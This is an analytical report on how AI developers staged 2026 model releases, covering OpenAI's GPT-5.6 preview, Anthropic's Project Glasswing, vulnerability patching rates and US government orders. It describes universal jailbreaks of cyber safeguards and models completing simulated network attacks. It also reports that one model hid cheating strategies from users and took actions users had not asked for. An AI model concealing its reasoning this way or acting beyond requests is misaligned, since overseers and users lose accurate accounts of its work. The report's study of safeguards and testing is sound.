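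At launch, OpenAI said that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. Because the comparison is with older models, the figure doesn't measure any change made during the preview. It also includes some legitimate work that the safeguards blocked. OpenAI called the approach conservative and planned to relax the safeguards as it learned from real use.

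Much of the testing looked for universal jailbreaks, the attacks that work across many requests. OpenAI worries about them more than about single-use tricks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. Suppose an attack needs 100 exchanges and one blocked answer ruins it. If a trick gets past the safeguards 95% of the time, independently in each exchange, the chance of getting through all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it works 99.9% of the time, the chance is about 90%. A small gain in reliability can turn a nearly useless trick into a dangerous one. (An attacker can also start again after a block, which is why OpenAI reviews accounts as well as individual answers.)

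The best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search barely weakened the model. With blocking switched off, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the first version of OpenAI's safeguards switched on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and the rate fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened them. These results and the 700,000 GPU hours were already in the June card, so OpenAI had finished this work before the preview began.

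The July card has much more about outside testing. Four private firms began attacking the safeguards on 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview. OpenAI let them read the reasoning of the program that blocks answers and see the classifiers' verdicts in real time. It reported that it had dealt with all their findings before launch.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had similar access and could also read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, including some that worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The institute often developed a jailbreak within hours, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

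OpenAI launched Sol to the public when it had good reason to think that undiscovered universal jailbreaks remained. It can point out that real attackers can't read its monitor's reasoning and risk losing their accounts while they experiment. It also argues that wide access helps defenders, because GPT‑5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. These are reasonable arguments for accepting some risk, but they don't show that the safeguards had become hard to break. The institute's jailbreaks were the kind that OpenAI had most wanted to prevent, and "within hours" leaves little margin even if an ordinary attacker would need many times longer.

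### What OpenAI said it had learned

OpenAI had planned to learn during the preview whether its safeguards interfered with normal work. But when it explains a change to the safeguards in the July card, it credits professional testers rather than the preview's customers. The new retry option does respond to the problem OpenAI had asked partners to report. A user whose request triggers a check can send it to a less capable model, which may still be good enough for the job.

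The institute also tested Sol's ability to carry out attacks, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Sol completed the simulation in 7 of 10 attempts, and GPT‑5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. The institute concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and it already had access to the network. Real networks are larger and more complicated than the simulation.

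OpenAI also changed how it described the model. In one passage of the June card, it wrote that models were better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them "in real attacks". In the July version of that passage, it instead compared finding and fixing flaws with reliably carrying out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. The new claim is narrower and fits the institute's results better, since a small company with weak security is a real target but not a hardened one. OpenAI kept the older wording in the card's opening summary.

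One known fault did not delay the launch of GPT‑5.6. In both June and July, OpenAI reported that the model was more likely than GPT‑5.5 to take actions users hadn't asked for, but that the rate was low.

OpenAI kept updating the card after launch. On 3 August it added results from GPT‑Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. In April it had similarly updated the GPT‑5.5 card to describe the safeguards for that model's API. Readers have to check the date of each addition to know what OpenAI had published at a given stage.

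### False refusals after launch

OpenAI published a measure of false refusals in biology. When it tested Sol without the separate monitors, the model answered 98.9% of harmless but advanced requests, up from 91.7% for GPT‑5.5. In use, the monitors may still block harmless requests that the model would answer.

Researchers complained about this after the public launch. A user in another forum thread, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, reported blocked biology work and suggested that trusted access seemed to exist only in the United States, or was hard for individuals elsewhere to get. A virologist in Taiwan wrote in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* that OpenAI's systems refused virology questions on a personal account. The virologist's university had no institutional account through which to apply for trusted access.

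We can't estimate how often this happens from a few complaints, but they do show that general availability may not help someone who works in a restricted field, since that person still needs OpenAI's approval for the requests that matter most. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* at least tells users that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean they have broken the rules.

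### Terms, monitoring and withdrawal

OpenAI published prices for GPT‑5.6 on the first day of the preview, but not the rest of the terms. Each partner's agreement with OpenAI determined how the partner could use the models, including whether it could build them into a product for its customers. OpenAI has since replaced the preview's conditions on its help page with information about its current ChatGPT plans.

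Data retention affects safety because OpenAI looks for patterns of misuse across conversations, which requires keeping or processing some of what customers write. In the preview announcement, OpenAI referred to its existing retention and review policies and gave no separate retention period for the preview. It was working with business customers on alternatives, such as privacy-preserving detection methods and safety controls that customers run themselves.

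OpenAI lets API customers attach an identifier to each of their users' requests so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the system may first respond to a possible violation by holding back an answer until a check is complete. For its specialised cyber models, OpenAI may also limit access temporarily while it reviews an account. OpenAI warns that the whole organisation can lose access if violations continue.

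Some of this monitoring depends on information that only the developer has in full. The UK institute found it much harder to catch Sol misbehaving from its actions alone than from its reasoning, the working notes it writes before answering. Sol would often describe a strategy as cheating in its reasoning, then play it down or leave it out of its message to the user. A partner who reads only the final message may miss a problem that OpenAI could detect. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on customer reports to find this kind of fault during a preview.

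OpenAI can block an account at either stage, but withdrawing a whole model is less disruptive during a limited preview. A preview partner knows that the terms are provisional and has an account representative to call, while a public customer may have built a business on the model. Anthropic had just had to pull back two models it had already launched, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* appeared. Easier withdrawal is one of the better reasons to hold a limited preview, even if the developer learns little from it.

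### Staging by capability

Developers can also stage a release by capability, giving many people the model but letting only some of them use its most dangerous abilities. GPT‑5.6 was staged in both ways. The public got the models on 9 July, but the safeguards still blocked anyone outside the trusted-access programme from using agents for large-scale vulnerability research and from developing exploits that chain several flaws together. Members of the programme are still monitored and can't get help with the highest-risk tasks.

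Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable 5 for the public version and Mythos 5 for the limited one, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Separate names make the difference between the versions clearer. Under a single name, a customer might read an impressive cybersecurity score and then find that the public version refuses to do that work. Separate names also let a developer give someone Fable without deciding whether to trust that person with Mythos. But because the underlying model is the same, anyone who defeats Fable's extra safeguards may get much of what Anthropic meant to keep for Mythos users.

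Access to GPT‑6 Astra expanded quickly after its limited release on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's later help page lists it as GPT‑6 Pro on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. Plus customers can use Astra in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, a tool for longer tasks, but the Free and Go plans don't include it. The advanced cyber functions remained limited to a small group. Calling Astra "available" in mid-September could therefore be accurate for office work but not for advanced security research.

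OpenAI also sells specialised cyber models, including GPT‑6 Cyber and GPT‑5.6 Cyber. It rates GPT‑5.6 Cyber High for cybersecurity and adds automated safeguards to both. By putting the restricted abilities in a separate model, OpenAI can train and price them separately and release the general model to the public without waiting for them.

Staging by capability keeps fewer people waiting than staging by user, because a translator or an accountant loses nothing when Astra refuses to write exploits. But the approach works only if the safeguards can distinguish permitted requests from prohibited ones and withstand deliberate attack. Staging by user depends less on safeguards, because people without an account can't jailbreak the model. A developer that doubts its safeguards has a good reason to limit the number of users as well.

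### What "preview" can mean

Software companies have long used the word "preview", often to mean a beta, an unfinished product that customers try so that the company can find and fix bugs. Companies also limit new services when they don't have enough computers to serve everyone. In a safety preview, a developer limits access while it, or a government, decides whether wider use would be safe enough.

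All of these reasons appear in OpenAI's announcement of GPT‑5.6.

| Reason for the limit | Example from GPT‑5.6 | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | More testing of the safeguards, and coordination with the government | Evidence that the risk of wider release is acceptable |
| Unfinished product | Partners' feedback on delays and wrongly blocked work | Fixes that make the product reliable enough |
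| Scarce computing capacity | A faster version on chips from Cerebras, at first for select customers | More chips |

The Cerebras limit was due to capacity, not to whether Sol was dangerous. OpenAI said it would restrict access "as we expand capacity". Usage limits can also look like a safety measure. When the later help page appeared, customers on the $200 Pro plan could send 200 messages a week to GPT‑6 Pro, and those on the cheapest business plan could send 15 a month. OpenAI tells customers that reaching such a limit doesn't by itself mean it has restricted their account.

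A restricted release does not show why the company restricted it. Google restricted initial access to its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, when it announced the model on 30 September 2026. The list of early users might look the same whether a company was waiting for safety results, bug fixes or chips. The reasons can also overlap, as they did for GPT‑5.6, and a company may prefer to emphasise the most flattering one, such as caution rather than a shortage of chips.

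The label "general availability" (GA) is also used loosely. In its release notes, *ملاحظات الإصدار* (2026), OpenAI marked GPT‑6.1 Terra "GA" on 26 October. According to the same entry, the model was still reaching ChatGPT accounts gradually, and its availability depended on the customer's plan, region and workspace settings. OpenAI had already opened the API and committed to the wider rollout, so this wasn't a safety preview. Still, a customer who read only the label might expect to find the model in the menu that day.

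### How a preview ends

GPT‑5.6 is an example of a preview that ended in wider release. *OpenAI to launch powerful new GPT-5.6 model publicly on July 9* (Khaleej Times, 2026), an AFP report published the day before the launch, said the US government had reportedly approved it. By then OpenAI had completed more outside tests and prepared the fuller system card it had promised. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026) described the launch of all three previewed models across ChatGPT, Codex and the API.

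A developer can also release less than it first planned, for example by withholding its largest model or blocking some abilities in the public version. OpenAI shelved its flagship GPT‑6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour in internal tests, without giving customers a preview, but still released the smaller GPT‑6.1 Terra.

The remaining possibility is that the developer withdraws the model. GPT‑6.1 Astra is only a partial example because OpenAI stopped it before any customer preview. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after launch because of a dispute with the government. Neither developer cancelled a release because preview partners found a serious fault. Such a cancellation would best show that a preview works as a test, so it would be useful to know how often it happens. Developers may find such faults and fix them quietly, or they may never find them because the preview is too short.

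OpenAI did not publish a test that GPT‑5.6 had to pass before it could leave the preview. It said in the announcement that it planned a general release "in the coming weeks", but said on the help page that it had set no date. It also promised to publish an updated system card at general availability, but that promise did not require the results in the card to be good.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on a confidential report on the safeguards. The company first decided that the safeguards were sufficient for the preview, and later that they were sufficient for general availability. Presumably it could accept more weaknesses while only a few known organisations had access. OpenAI did not publicly explain how much stronger the safeguards had to become before the second decision.

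A developer that chooses the condition after seeing the results can nearly always find a plausible one that its model passes. GPT‑5.6 would have failed if the condition had been that expert testers could no longer find universal jailbreaks, but OpenAI could claim to have passed if it only had to address the jailbreaks that testers had already reported. A condition about false refusals would have needed a figure from the partners' work.

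OpenAI could have published a minimum standard for its own safeguards and added that the government's decision was separate. It had reasons not to promise too much, since it could not control how long the government would take and new kinds of attack might have made a fixed test out of date, but neither ruled out a minimum standard. Without one, outsiders could not tell whether the preview ended on 9 July because the safeguards were ready or because the government had stopped objecting.

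## Giving defenders access first

A model that finds security holes can help both defenders and attackers. A developer can favour defenders by giving them earlier or fuller access than possible attackers, a policy known as differential access. The "trusted partners" in Executive Order 14409 reflect a similar idea. A limited preview can help defenders even if the developer learns nothing from it, as long as they get enough time.

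### From a flaw to an installed patch

A head start for defenders works through a chain of events:

1. A model searches a program's code and reports possible flaws.
2. Somebody reproduces each one to check that it is real and judge how serious it is.
3. The finder privately tells the maintainer, the person or company that looks after the program.
4. The maintainer writes and releases a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw.
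5. Users install the patch.
6. Attackers get a model that could have found the same flaw.

The preview helps only to the extent that users install patches before attackers get a model with the same capability. Until users install the patch for a flaw, the head start has not protected them from it.

People who find a software flaw usually wait 90 days before they publish it, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Users need those 45 days to install the patch because attackers can compare the old code with the new code, identify the flaw, and target anyone who hasn't updated.

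IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* explains that, until recently, finding unknown flaws was slow, expensive work for skilled people. This gave users some protection because attackers had to do that work too. A model that makes the search cheap removes that protection, but it doesn't make hospitals install updates any faster.

### Promote, manage or deny

Proponents of differential access distinguish three approaches, and the choice depends mainly on how dangerous the capability is.

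| Approach | When it fits | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities, especially ones that open models already match | Open release, or incentives and early access to encourage defenders to adopt it | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities | Identity checks, and levels of access that depend on the user | Slow and complicated to run, and small organisations may lose out |
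| Deny by default | The highest risks, such as giving a small criminal group the abilities of a state | A few vetted defenders, strict security and constant monitoring | Most defenders go without |

A developer using managed access might let the maker of a major operating system use a model with almost no safeguards. It might let an independent researcher use the model to build a small demonstration of a flaw, but not to plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else would get the ordinary public version. Proponents recommend rating a model by its strongest cyber skill, because an attacker will use whichever skill works.

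Even a "deny by default" approach gives some defenders access. If nobody outside the developer can use a powerful model, and a rival then builds one or a thief steals it, defenders face the new attacks unprepared. Proponents call this danger an "offensive overhang".

A developer also has to decide who counts as a defender. The usual proposal is to look at how many people depend on an organisation and whether it can use the model safely. Both criteria generally favour big technology companies.

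### Claude Mythos Preview

The largest test of the idea so far began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave selected organisations, but not the public, access to it through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

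Partners were to use the model for defence, on their own systems and on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic's Claude Mythos And 'Project Glasswing'* lists the expected work, including searching code for flaws, testing finished programs without seeing their source code, and penetration testing, in which a company attacks its own systems to find weak points. Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

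After about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't check most of these figures, because publishing the details before users have installed the patches would help attackers.

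Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it has published much more about that work. By 22 May, outside security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated high or critical. About 91% were real, and 62% were in fact high or critical. One flaw, in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, would have let an attacker forge the certificate a browser uses to check that it has reached a real bank.

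*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records how many reports had led to patches by June. The November update to the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) shows how far the work had progressed by then.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without an independent check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
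| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

These percentages make patching look somewhat worse than it is. Many reports were recent, some of the unchecked ones are probably false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic also says in *About this dashboard* (2026) that it removed many duplicates from the November totals, so the two dates are not perfectly comparable. On the other hand, "patched" means only that a maintainer has released a fix, and nobody knows how many users have installed it.

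Even among serious flaws, maintainers had patched only 75 (14%) of the 530 that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

A backlog also forms before findings reach the maintainers. By November, security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent on only 1,862 of them through that route. Some of the rest were duplicates or known bugs, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report others. Finding flaws was no longer the slow part of the process, which is a problem for a programme that mainly offers defenders a better way to find them.

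Companies can patch their own code much faster because they don't have to wait for a volunteer to read a report. Business customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that runs on a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

### How capable the model was

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview independently. The model succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also used "The Last Ones", a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The simulated attack has 32 steps, from first looking around a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

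AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the cyber range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The later version also solved an industrial control system range in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had failed to solve it.

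This range was easier to attack than a well-run company network because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them. That is still worrying, because there are many such networks.

### OpenAI's standing programme

Project Glasswing gave chosen organisations access to a particular model. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a standing programme that lets vetted security workers use a model for tasks its public version refuses, such as building exploits that chain several flaws together.

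Anthropic runs a similar scheme alongside Glasswing. Its Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models for legitimate work without some of the usual safeguards.

A standing programme can reach many more people than a list of partners, including those who look for flaws in other people's software, and the developer doesn't have to build a new list for every model. But it gives defenders fuller access without guaranteeing earlier access. Members of OpenAI's programme had no guaranteed place in the GPT‑5.6 preview, so some vetted defenders got the model on the same day as everyone else. After that, their advantage over attackers depended on safeguards that AISI's testers had repeatedly broken within hours.

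### How soon attackers catch up

A head start can end if someone steals the model or jailbreaks a public version, or if another developer releases a model that is as good. OpenAI released such a model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, to the public on 9 July, just 93 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Sol finished AISI's 32-step range in 7 of 10 attempts. Attackers still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards to misuse Sol, but safeguards on an open-weight model do not last long because users can remove them.

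AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two leading open-weight models, GLM‑5.2 and DeepSeek V4‑Pro, with older closed ones. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks and also ran them on its cyber ranges. For each open model, it looked for the closed model with similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

GLM‑5.2 came out in June 2026. On the short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 32-step range it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The open models were also cheaper. A full attempt at the range cost an estimated $46 with GLM‑5.2, compared with about $85 with either Claude model.

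Neither open model had matched Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether later ones would repeat that jump. The evidence since then is mixed. In July, a joint UK and US test put Kimi K3, another open-weight model, significantly below the newest closed models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag for the later GLM‑5.3 at 6 to 7 months. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM‑5.3 did reach the level of Mythos Preview. If he is right, defenders' head start with Mythos Preview lasted about as long as AISI's figures suggest.

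By then, closed models had advanced further. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every run they completed, while Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 for a successful run with GPT‑6.2 Astra. The test again had no human defenders, AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

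Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to have comparable abilities during 2027. Defenders will then face a new set of findable flaws while many of those found by Mythos Preview are still unpatched.

### How much a head start protects

A longer preview gives maintainers time to patch more flaws. Suppose each unpatched flaw has the same chance of being patched each day, and the average wait is 60 days. The share patched by the end of a t-day preview is then 1 − e^(−t/60). Half the flaws are patched after about 42 days, but the last few take much longer.

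Users also have to install the patches. If that takes another 60 days on average, the share of flaws with an installed patch after t days is 1 − (1 + t/60)e^(−t/60), which grows slowly at first because almost every flaw still lacks a patch.

The 60-day average is an assumption, and Anthropic's dashboard suggests that it is too optimistic for open-source software. Maintainers had patched 629 flaws by 2 November. Even if all of these were among the 1,596 that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, only 39% of that group would have been patched at least 164 days after being reported. With a 60-day average, the share would be over 90%. An average of about 330 days fits the 39% much better.

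| Head start | Patched, 60-day average | Patched and installed, 60 days for each | Patched, 330-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days (the GPT‑5.6 preview) | 19% | 2% | 4% |
| 120 days (about 4 months) | 86% | 59% | 30% |
| 210 days (about 7 months) | 97% | 86% | 47% |

The 330-day figure is rough. False alarms and duplicates among the May reports would make the real average shorter, as would patches that Anthropic missed. If most of the 629 patches were for flaws reported after May, the real average would be longer. The formulas also give every flaw equal weight, though a flaw in Windows matters far more than one in a program with 50 users. Large companies fix their own products quickly, so 60 days may be about right for them, or even too long.

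Most patches would still take longer than 13 days under any of these assumptions. A preview meant mainly to give defenders a head start would have to last months. OpenAI could fairly reply that the GPT‑5.6 preview had other purposes, and that its safeguards continued to hinder attackers after the public launch.

Faster patching can also achieve more than a longer preview. If patching takes 330 days on average, extending the head start from 120 to 210 days raises the patched share from 30% to 47%. Keeping the 120-day head start but cutting the average to 60 days raises it to 86%. For open-source software, paying people to check reports and write fixes may therefore protect more users than another three months of exclusive access. Anthropic has started to help with this through a partnership with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project that supports maintainers.

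### Who gets left out

All 11 of the outside launch partners are based in the United States, and most are very large. The list did not include small hospitals, banks in other countries, or individual volunteers who maintain widely used code.

The usual reply is that defenders without access benefit anyway. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a hospital gets the patch without needing access to the model or staff who know how to use it. A security company with access can protect hundreds of customers at once. Giving access to companies like these is probably the quickest way to protect the most people with a given number of accounts, which is a good reason to begin with the makers of common software.

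Giving defenders access first works less well for problems specific to one hospital, such as a badly configured network or an old scanner that no longer gets updates. The National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to patch within hours and to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that they can't patch. A hospital with one IT technician may be unable to do either. Proponents of differential access have suggested that a developer or government could use a restricted model to test other organisations' defences for them. The hospital would then get a list of its weaknesses without needing access to the model, but it would still need someone to fix them.

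Open-source maintainers have a different complaint, since many of them already get more reports than they can handle. A commenter on Bruce Schneier's security blog relayed the question of why Anthropic doesn't attach a patch to each report. Patches would help, but maintainers would still have to check that each one works and doesn't break anything else. More access to the model would help maintainers who want to use it for that checking, but it wouldn't give the others more time.

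Anthropic said in May that it would work with the US and allied governments to add partners. This doesn't help defenders in countries that aren't US allies, even though they may run the same software. Open-weight models fill part of this gap, and Lambert argues that they help balance attack and defence. But they give defenders no head start, because attackers can get them on the same day.

### Commercial advantage and leaks

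CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and several other partners compete in cloud computing. Early access lets them learn to use the best available model, improve what they sell, and tell customers they have something a smaller rival doesn't. Anthropic also offered to subsidise their use of the model. The partners can answer that their products protect a great many people, who would be exposed for longer if the partners were excluded for the sake of fairness.

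Both points are reasonable, but the second weakens as time passes. A month's exclusive access to fix dangerous flaws is easier to defend than a year in which a few firms build new products around the model. Anthropic has reduced the advantage a little by adding partners and by offering qualifying customers the tools it developed with the first group, though those customers still had to run the tools on its weaker public models.

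Each new partner also adds more accounts that an attacker could steal. Partners use the model online and don't hold a copy of its weights, so closing a stolen account ends the thief's access, but the thief still knows about any flaws already found. The project's records may be almost as valuable as the model, because anyone who stole the details of unpatched flaws would not need Mythos Preview to find them. By November, Anthropic had reported 4,458 open-source flaws for which it knew of no patch.

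Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding instead of the details. A hash is a string of characters computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but altering the text would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes a finding, readers can recompute the hash to confirm that the company had already recorded the same finding. Withholding the details protects users in the meantime, but it doesn't protect the underlying records from theft.

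### Danger as marketing

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers how good the model is. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. He thought it odd that the figures showed so many flaws and so few patches.

Checking and fixing flaws is slow, which explains much of that gap. The hashes will let outsiders check more of the claims as Anthropic publishes its findings, though they can't show how much harm the flaws would have done. AISI's tests are stronger evidence that the model was unusually capable, because AISI wasn't selling a product.

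Some sceptics had noticed that Mythos Preview scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT‑5.5. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* that some of those results came from an earlier version, which was close to GPT‑5.5. The tests were also nearly too easy to separate the two models. Epoch AI found the April version much better at developing exploits.

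Lambert accepts that the model was capable but thinks people exaggerated what would happen if attackers got it. In early autumn, he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights in April. His evidence was that GLM‑5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed.

A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". By the end of the month, Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. He also described an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM‑5.3, an open model, to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. This was possible even though Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in Firefox months earlier.

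Black October is inconclusive. A surge in disclosures may mean that attackers have new tools, but a successful defensive programme would also produce one, since defenders disclose the flaws they find. Counting break-ins that used flaws already reported but not yet patched would be more informative, because in those cases defenders had a head start but didn't patch the flaw in time.

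## How government requests have changed launch dates

In June 2026 the US government intervened in two releases of frontier models within two weeks. It used a legal order to force Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline three days after their launch. OpenAI then agreed to a government request to offer GPT‑5.6 to only about 20 customers at first. No US law required either company to get permission before launching a model, and Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June, made early government access voluntary.

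### Four kinds of pressure

Officials can influence a launch in ways that leave the developer more or less choice.

| Means | Legal force | What refusal could cost | Example from June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing: the developer shows officials a model and its plans | None | Officials may first object after launch, when changes are more disruptive | Anthropic and OpenAI both briefed officials |
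| Informal request to wait or to limit access | None | Goodwill, and possibly an order | Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT‑5.6 |
| Warning from a senior official | None by itself | A greater risk of an order, if the official can issue one | The Commerce Secretary called OpenAI's chief executive |
| Binding order under existing law | Full, unless a court blocks it | Criminal and civil penalties | The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models |

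The government may still restrict a model after the developer has briefed it. Anthropic worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Officials raised no objection when Anthropic announced its plan to release the model, according to reporting by the news site The Information, relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. They ordered restrictions three days after the launch.

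Neither a request nor a warning is legally binding, but they differ in what the developer expects to happen next. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they didn't follow the voluntary path, as S&P Global (2026) reported. A developer can still legally decline the next request, but it now has to take his statement into account.

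### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence, until further notice, to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

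The restriction also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed online. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. An administration official confirmed this in Axios' *Scoop* (12 June 2026), saying that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Neither of Anthropic's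 posts about the episode mentions such a request. A request made between 9 and 12 June would be consistent with The Information's report that officials raised no objection before the launch.

The official also told Axios that keeping the model locked down would give the government the time it needed, perhaps a few weeks, to strengthen its own security. This is the head-start argument applied to federal agencies. Patching rates for open-source software suggest that a few weeks would not achieve much, though an agency can sometimes secure its own systems faster.

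Export law was also poorly suited to addressing a jailbreak, because anyone can use a jailbreak and the order restricted only foreigners. The order shut out American attackers only because Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a British hospital lost access.

### The disputed jailbreak

The report that reached the government came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main backers. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it stood to lose from a withdrawal. Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had also raised the matter with the White House. He told the committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and named CAISI as the body that makes such evaluations.

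The researchers had found prompts that got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only the vulnerabilities, calling them minor and already known. It first mentioned the exploit code 18 days later, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic's main defence was that the withdrawn model, Fable, gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. It reported that several weaker models, including GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

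The company also argued that the jailbreak was narrow. It had set Fable's classifiers to block any request that did not look clearly safe, including many that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls these blocked but mostly harmless requests a safety margin. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique unlocked only routine defensive work, which fell within that margin. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable.

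Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and badly wanted the models back. But Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond those other public models pose, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). More than a hundred technology and security executives, at companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, in a letter to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders with no real risk to justify it, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported. Some of them presumably wanted a useful product back, but their companies would also be obvious targets if attackers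 got the model's full abilities.

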